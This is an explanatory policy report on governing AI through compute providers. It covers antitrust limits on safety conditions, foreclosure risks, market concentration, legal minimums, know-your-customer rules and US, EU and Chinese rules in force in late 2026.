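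AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law could already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel, or whether such cooperation needed special protection.

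A narrow safety condition should be easier to defend under competition law than a general slowdown. If providers required developers to pass a safety test before releasing a model, developers that passed could still compete on price, quality and speed. An agreement to delay every new model would restrict what customers could buy even if the models were safe.

### When the provider also sells AI models

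A provider acting alone can also harm competition. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all rent compute to developers and sell their own AI models, so they may profit from conditions that make a rival's product more expensive. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier uses its control of an input to weaken or exclude its competitors.

Suppose the provider earns $15 in rent on each of the developer's customers and $60 on each customer of its own model. A demanding safety condition forces the developer to raise its price, and 1,000 customers leave. The provider loses $15,000 in rent. If 400 of those customers switch to its own model, it gains $24,000, so the condition is profitable even if it does nothing for safety. If only 200 switch, it gains $12,000 and loses $3,000 overall. With these margins, the provider profits when more than a quarter of the lost customers switch to its model.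 If the developer had been more careful than the provider's own AI lab, the condition would also move customers to the less safe model.

AI developers, one step down the supply chain from compute providers, already use their terms to restrict rivals. Anthropic forbids customers from using its models to build competing products. It cut off the coding start-up Windsurf in 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy it, and later cut off OpenAI itself, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. These were openly commercial decisions about access to models, but a compute provider could make a similar decision and call it a safety measure.

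American law offers little protection against this. Section 2 of the Sherman Act applies to companies that gain or keep monopoly power by excluding rivals. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2004, even a monopolist has usually been free to refuse to deal with a competitor, with narrow exceptions, such as when a company gives up a profitable relationship to damage a rival. Brookings recommends banning unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, but considers the ban unlikely to pass Congress.

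Article 102 of the EU treaty bans the abuse of a dominant position, including unequal terms for equivalent customers. In a 2025 case about Google's refusal to let an electric-car charging app run on Android Auto, the EU's highest court ruled that a dominant company can abuse its position by refusing access to a platform it built for others to use, even if rivals could survive without that access. But the company may refuse if access would endanger the platform's integrity or security. A dominant compute provider might defend a safety condition on similar grounds, although harm to third parties differs from a threat to the provider's own systems.

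Both laws apply only to powerful providers, and rented AI compute has no obvious monopolist. Meyers and Bourreau found that the three big clouds seemed to win an even higher share of business from AI developers than from other customers, but they also saw room for smaller firms to grow. Brookings points out that cutting off a rival does serious damage only if the rival has no alternative provider. A developer that can switch providers can avoid abusive conditions as well as useful safety conditions.

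Providers can make abuse less likely by applying each condition to their own AI labs and letting an outsider decide who has met it. Identical rules can still favour large companies. A $2 million set of tests would take 10% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 million and 0.01% for one that earns $20 billion. A condition that applied only above a certain amount of compute would spare most small developers.

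### Many providers or few

People who worry about dangerous AI often see advantages in a concentrated compute market. A single provider would have no rivals to undercut its safety condition, but if there are several providers, one exception may be enough to let every careless developer through. If each provider has a 90% chance of keeping its condition, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 73% with three providers and 12% with twenty. A regulator can also inspect three companies more easily than twenty. Egan and Heim favour oversight through compute partly because most cloud companies are in the United States and therefore subject to its law.

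Critics of concentration doubt that a few powerful companies would use their position to promote safety. A single provider could keep its safety condition, but it could also drop it without losing customers, or demand a higher price instead. Its mistakes would affect every developer. The companies setting the rules would also often be judging their competitors. The lead lawyer for the subscribers told Huamani that AI would spin out of control if private agreements between the most powerful companies governed its safety.

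The evidence so far does not settle the argument. A 2025 paper by Meyers and Bourreau, which received support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, concluded that the large cloud providers had on balance helped competition between developers by lowering the cost of entry. Yet no published contract from this concentrated market offers a discount for safety. Concentration helps more with enforcing a condition set by someone other than the providers than with finding a provider willing to set one.

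### How a legal minimum stops undercutting

Suppose A and B have both adopted a condition that costs developers $10 million a year, and a new developer is choosing between them. Competition keeps both prices at $100 million. If either provider drops the condition while the other keeps it, it can charge nearly $110 million and still be the cheaper option overall, so each could earn almost $10 million more by dropping it.

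A legal penalty can remove that gain. If the authorities detect one violation in four, the fine has to be more than $40 million, because B would otherwise expect to profit from breaking the rule. If they detect half, a fine just above $20 million is enough.

A legal minimum also shifts the cost of the precaution from the provider to the developer, which passes some of it on to its customers. In the first example, A had to cut its price by the full cost of the condition because B had no such condition. Once the law binds both, the developer saves nothing by moving to B, so A can charge $108 million again. Careful providers therefore have a financial reason to ask for such a law. That does not make the law a bad idea, but it helps explain why others suspect these providers of trying to protect themselves from competition.

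The law mainly has to cover the closest substitutes, not every provider in the world. If moving to a foreign provider outside the law would cost a developer $20 million, the developer would still accept a condition that cost it less than that. The law also has to be strict enough to matter, since a weak minimum can lead other firms in the chain to do less, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues.

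Providers that obey a law have not made an agreement with one another, so they largely avoid the cartel problem. They could still form a cartel by agreeing on matters the law leaves open, such as how much to charge for compliance.

### Checking who the customer is

The most detailed proposals for a legal minimum borrow from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to check who their clients are. Egan and Heim proposed a similar scheme for compute in 2023. It would work as follows:

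1. The government sets a threshold in total calculations, high enough to leave out most developers, and revises it as training becomes more efficient.
2. Providers verify the identity of customers above the threshold, look for fraud and keep records.
3. Providers report customers that match a high-risk profile written by the government, which can order them to deny access.
4. The US Commerce Department builds up the expertise to run the scheme and works with other countries on common rules.

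The scheme would mostly use information that providers already collect for billing. Egan and Heim argue that cloud access is easier to control than chips, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while an exported chip cannot be taken back. They oppose a complete ban on Chinese customers, which might push those customers to develop their own chips or rent elsewhere. They admit that providers would have to work with each other and with the government to catch customers who split their work between providers.

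In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal rested on Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, which dealt with foreign hackers who rented American servers, and Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, which added the training of large AI models.

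Under the proposal, American providers would collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet address. They would verify the identities of foreign customers and of anyone who owned at least 25% of such a customer or had substantial control over it. They would also report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks would apply to foreign customers of any size, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to concentrate on the largest users.

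The rule included a pass-down clause backed by law. American providers would have had to make their foreign resellers verify customers too, and could not have supplied resellers that failed to report large training runs. But the rule did not count American providers' foreign subsidiaries as American, so a customer might have avoided some of the checks by renting from one.

Some critics of an earlier draft of the rule, in 2021, warned that skilled hackers would evade identity checks and that the threat of restrictions would drive foreign customers to providers abroad. The internet infrastructure association i2Coalition (2024) said the 2024 version would harm companies, users' privacy and ultimately national security.

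President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training and the new duties of foreign resellers. The 2021 order remained in place, so the Commerce Department could still have required checks on foreign customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

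### The position in late 2026

The United States has since returned to the subject through export controls, which for years did not cover remote access. In 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department took the view that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country.

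A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January allowed the government to approve exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The exporter must show that American customers have enough supply, and the recipient must check who uses the chips remotely and keep out forbidden parties. In March the government withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

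The most important change took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. That is about 760 H200s, which would cost roughly $36 million a year to rent at Nebius's on-demand rate. Data centres that already supplied such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

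The rule applies to chips under American control wherever they are, so a provider using them in Malaysia cannot ignore it to undercut one in Texas. The threshold also applies to linked data centres as a group, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting work between them, though a customer might still rent smaller amounts from unconnected providers. A government could attach safety conditions to chips in the same way. Egan and Heim cite a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to supply leading American chips only to buyers that accept minimum AI standards.

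The November rule treats developers according to where they have their headquarters, regardless of how careful they are. Chinese developers need a licensed data centre, while American developers can rent as many chips as they can afford.

The EU places its main AI safety duties on developers. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A developer that rents its chips can do this only with its provider's help, so the law gives it a reason to demand better security from the provider. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, also requires cloud and data-centre companies to secure their own systems and report significant incidents.

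Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to check users' real identities for services such as internet access and domain registration. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for services offered to the public that could influence opinion. The company offering the AI service is responsible for the assessment, which covers political content as well as other risks.

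| Rule | What it asks of compute providers | Type of duty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of January 2024 | Verify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Identify and report | Not enacted |
| US rule of January 2026 | Recipients of certain chips in China must screen remote users | Identify | In force |
| US Cloud Security Act | May report suspected misuse | Voluntary reporting | Introduced in June |
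| US rule of November 2026 | Chips need a licence if a data centre serves large customers from certain countries | Identify | In force |
| EU NIS2 directive | Secure their own systems and report incidents | Security and reporting | In force |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Check users' identities for certain services | Identify | In force |

### Identifying customers and judging safety

None of these rules requires a compute provider to decide whether a developer's model is safe, which its billing records could not show anyway.

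A duty to judge safety could also make providers too cautious. Suppose a provider earns $3 million from each developer but has to pay a $50 million fine if the developer turns out to be unsafe. It would refuse any developer it thought had more than a 6% chance of being unsafe, including many that would have caused no harm. A provider with its own AI models might also use the duty as an excuse to refuse competitors.

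But identity checks alone do little to change the conduct of well-known developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, because their identities are already public. Reports about these developers are useful mainly because officials can learn from them when a large training run is under way and ask what precautions the developer has taken.

A law could connect the two duties without requiring providers to do both. A public body or an approved auditor would assess the developer and issue a certificate. The provider would have to see a valid certificate before supplying more than a set amount of compute, and report any customer that tried to get around the limit. Egan and Heim describe providers as a "natural checkpoint" for future rules of this kind. The provider would need to check only the certificate and the amount of compute, and a developer could not avoid the condition by switching to another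 provider under the same law. Companies that train models in their own data centres would need a certificate too, or the rule would favour Google and SpaceX over the developers that rent from them. Egan and Heim suggest that their scheme could eventually cover such in-house computing.
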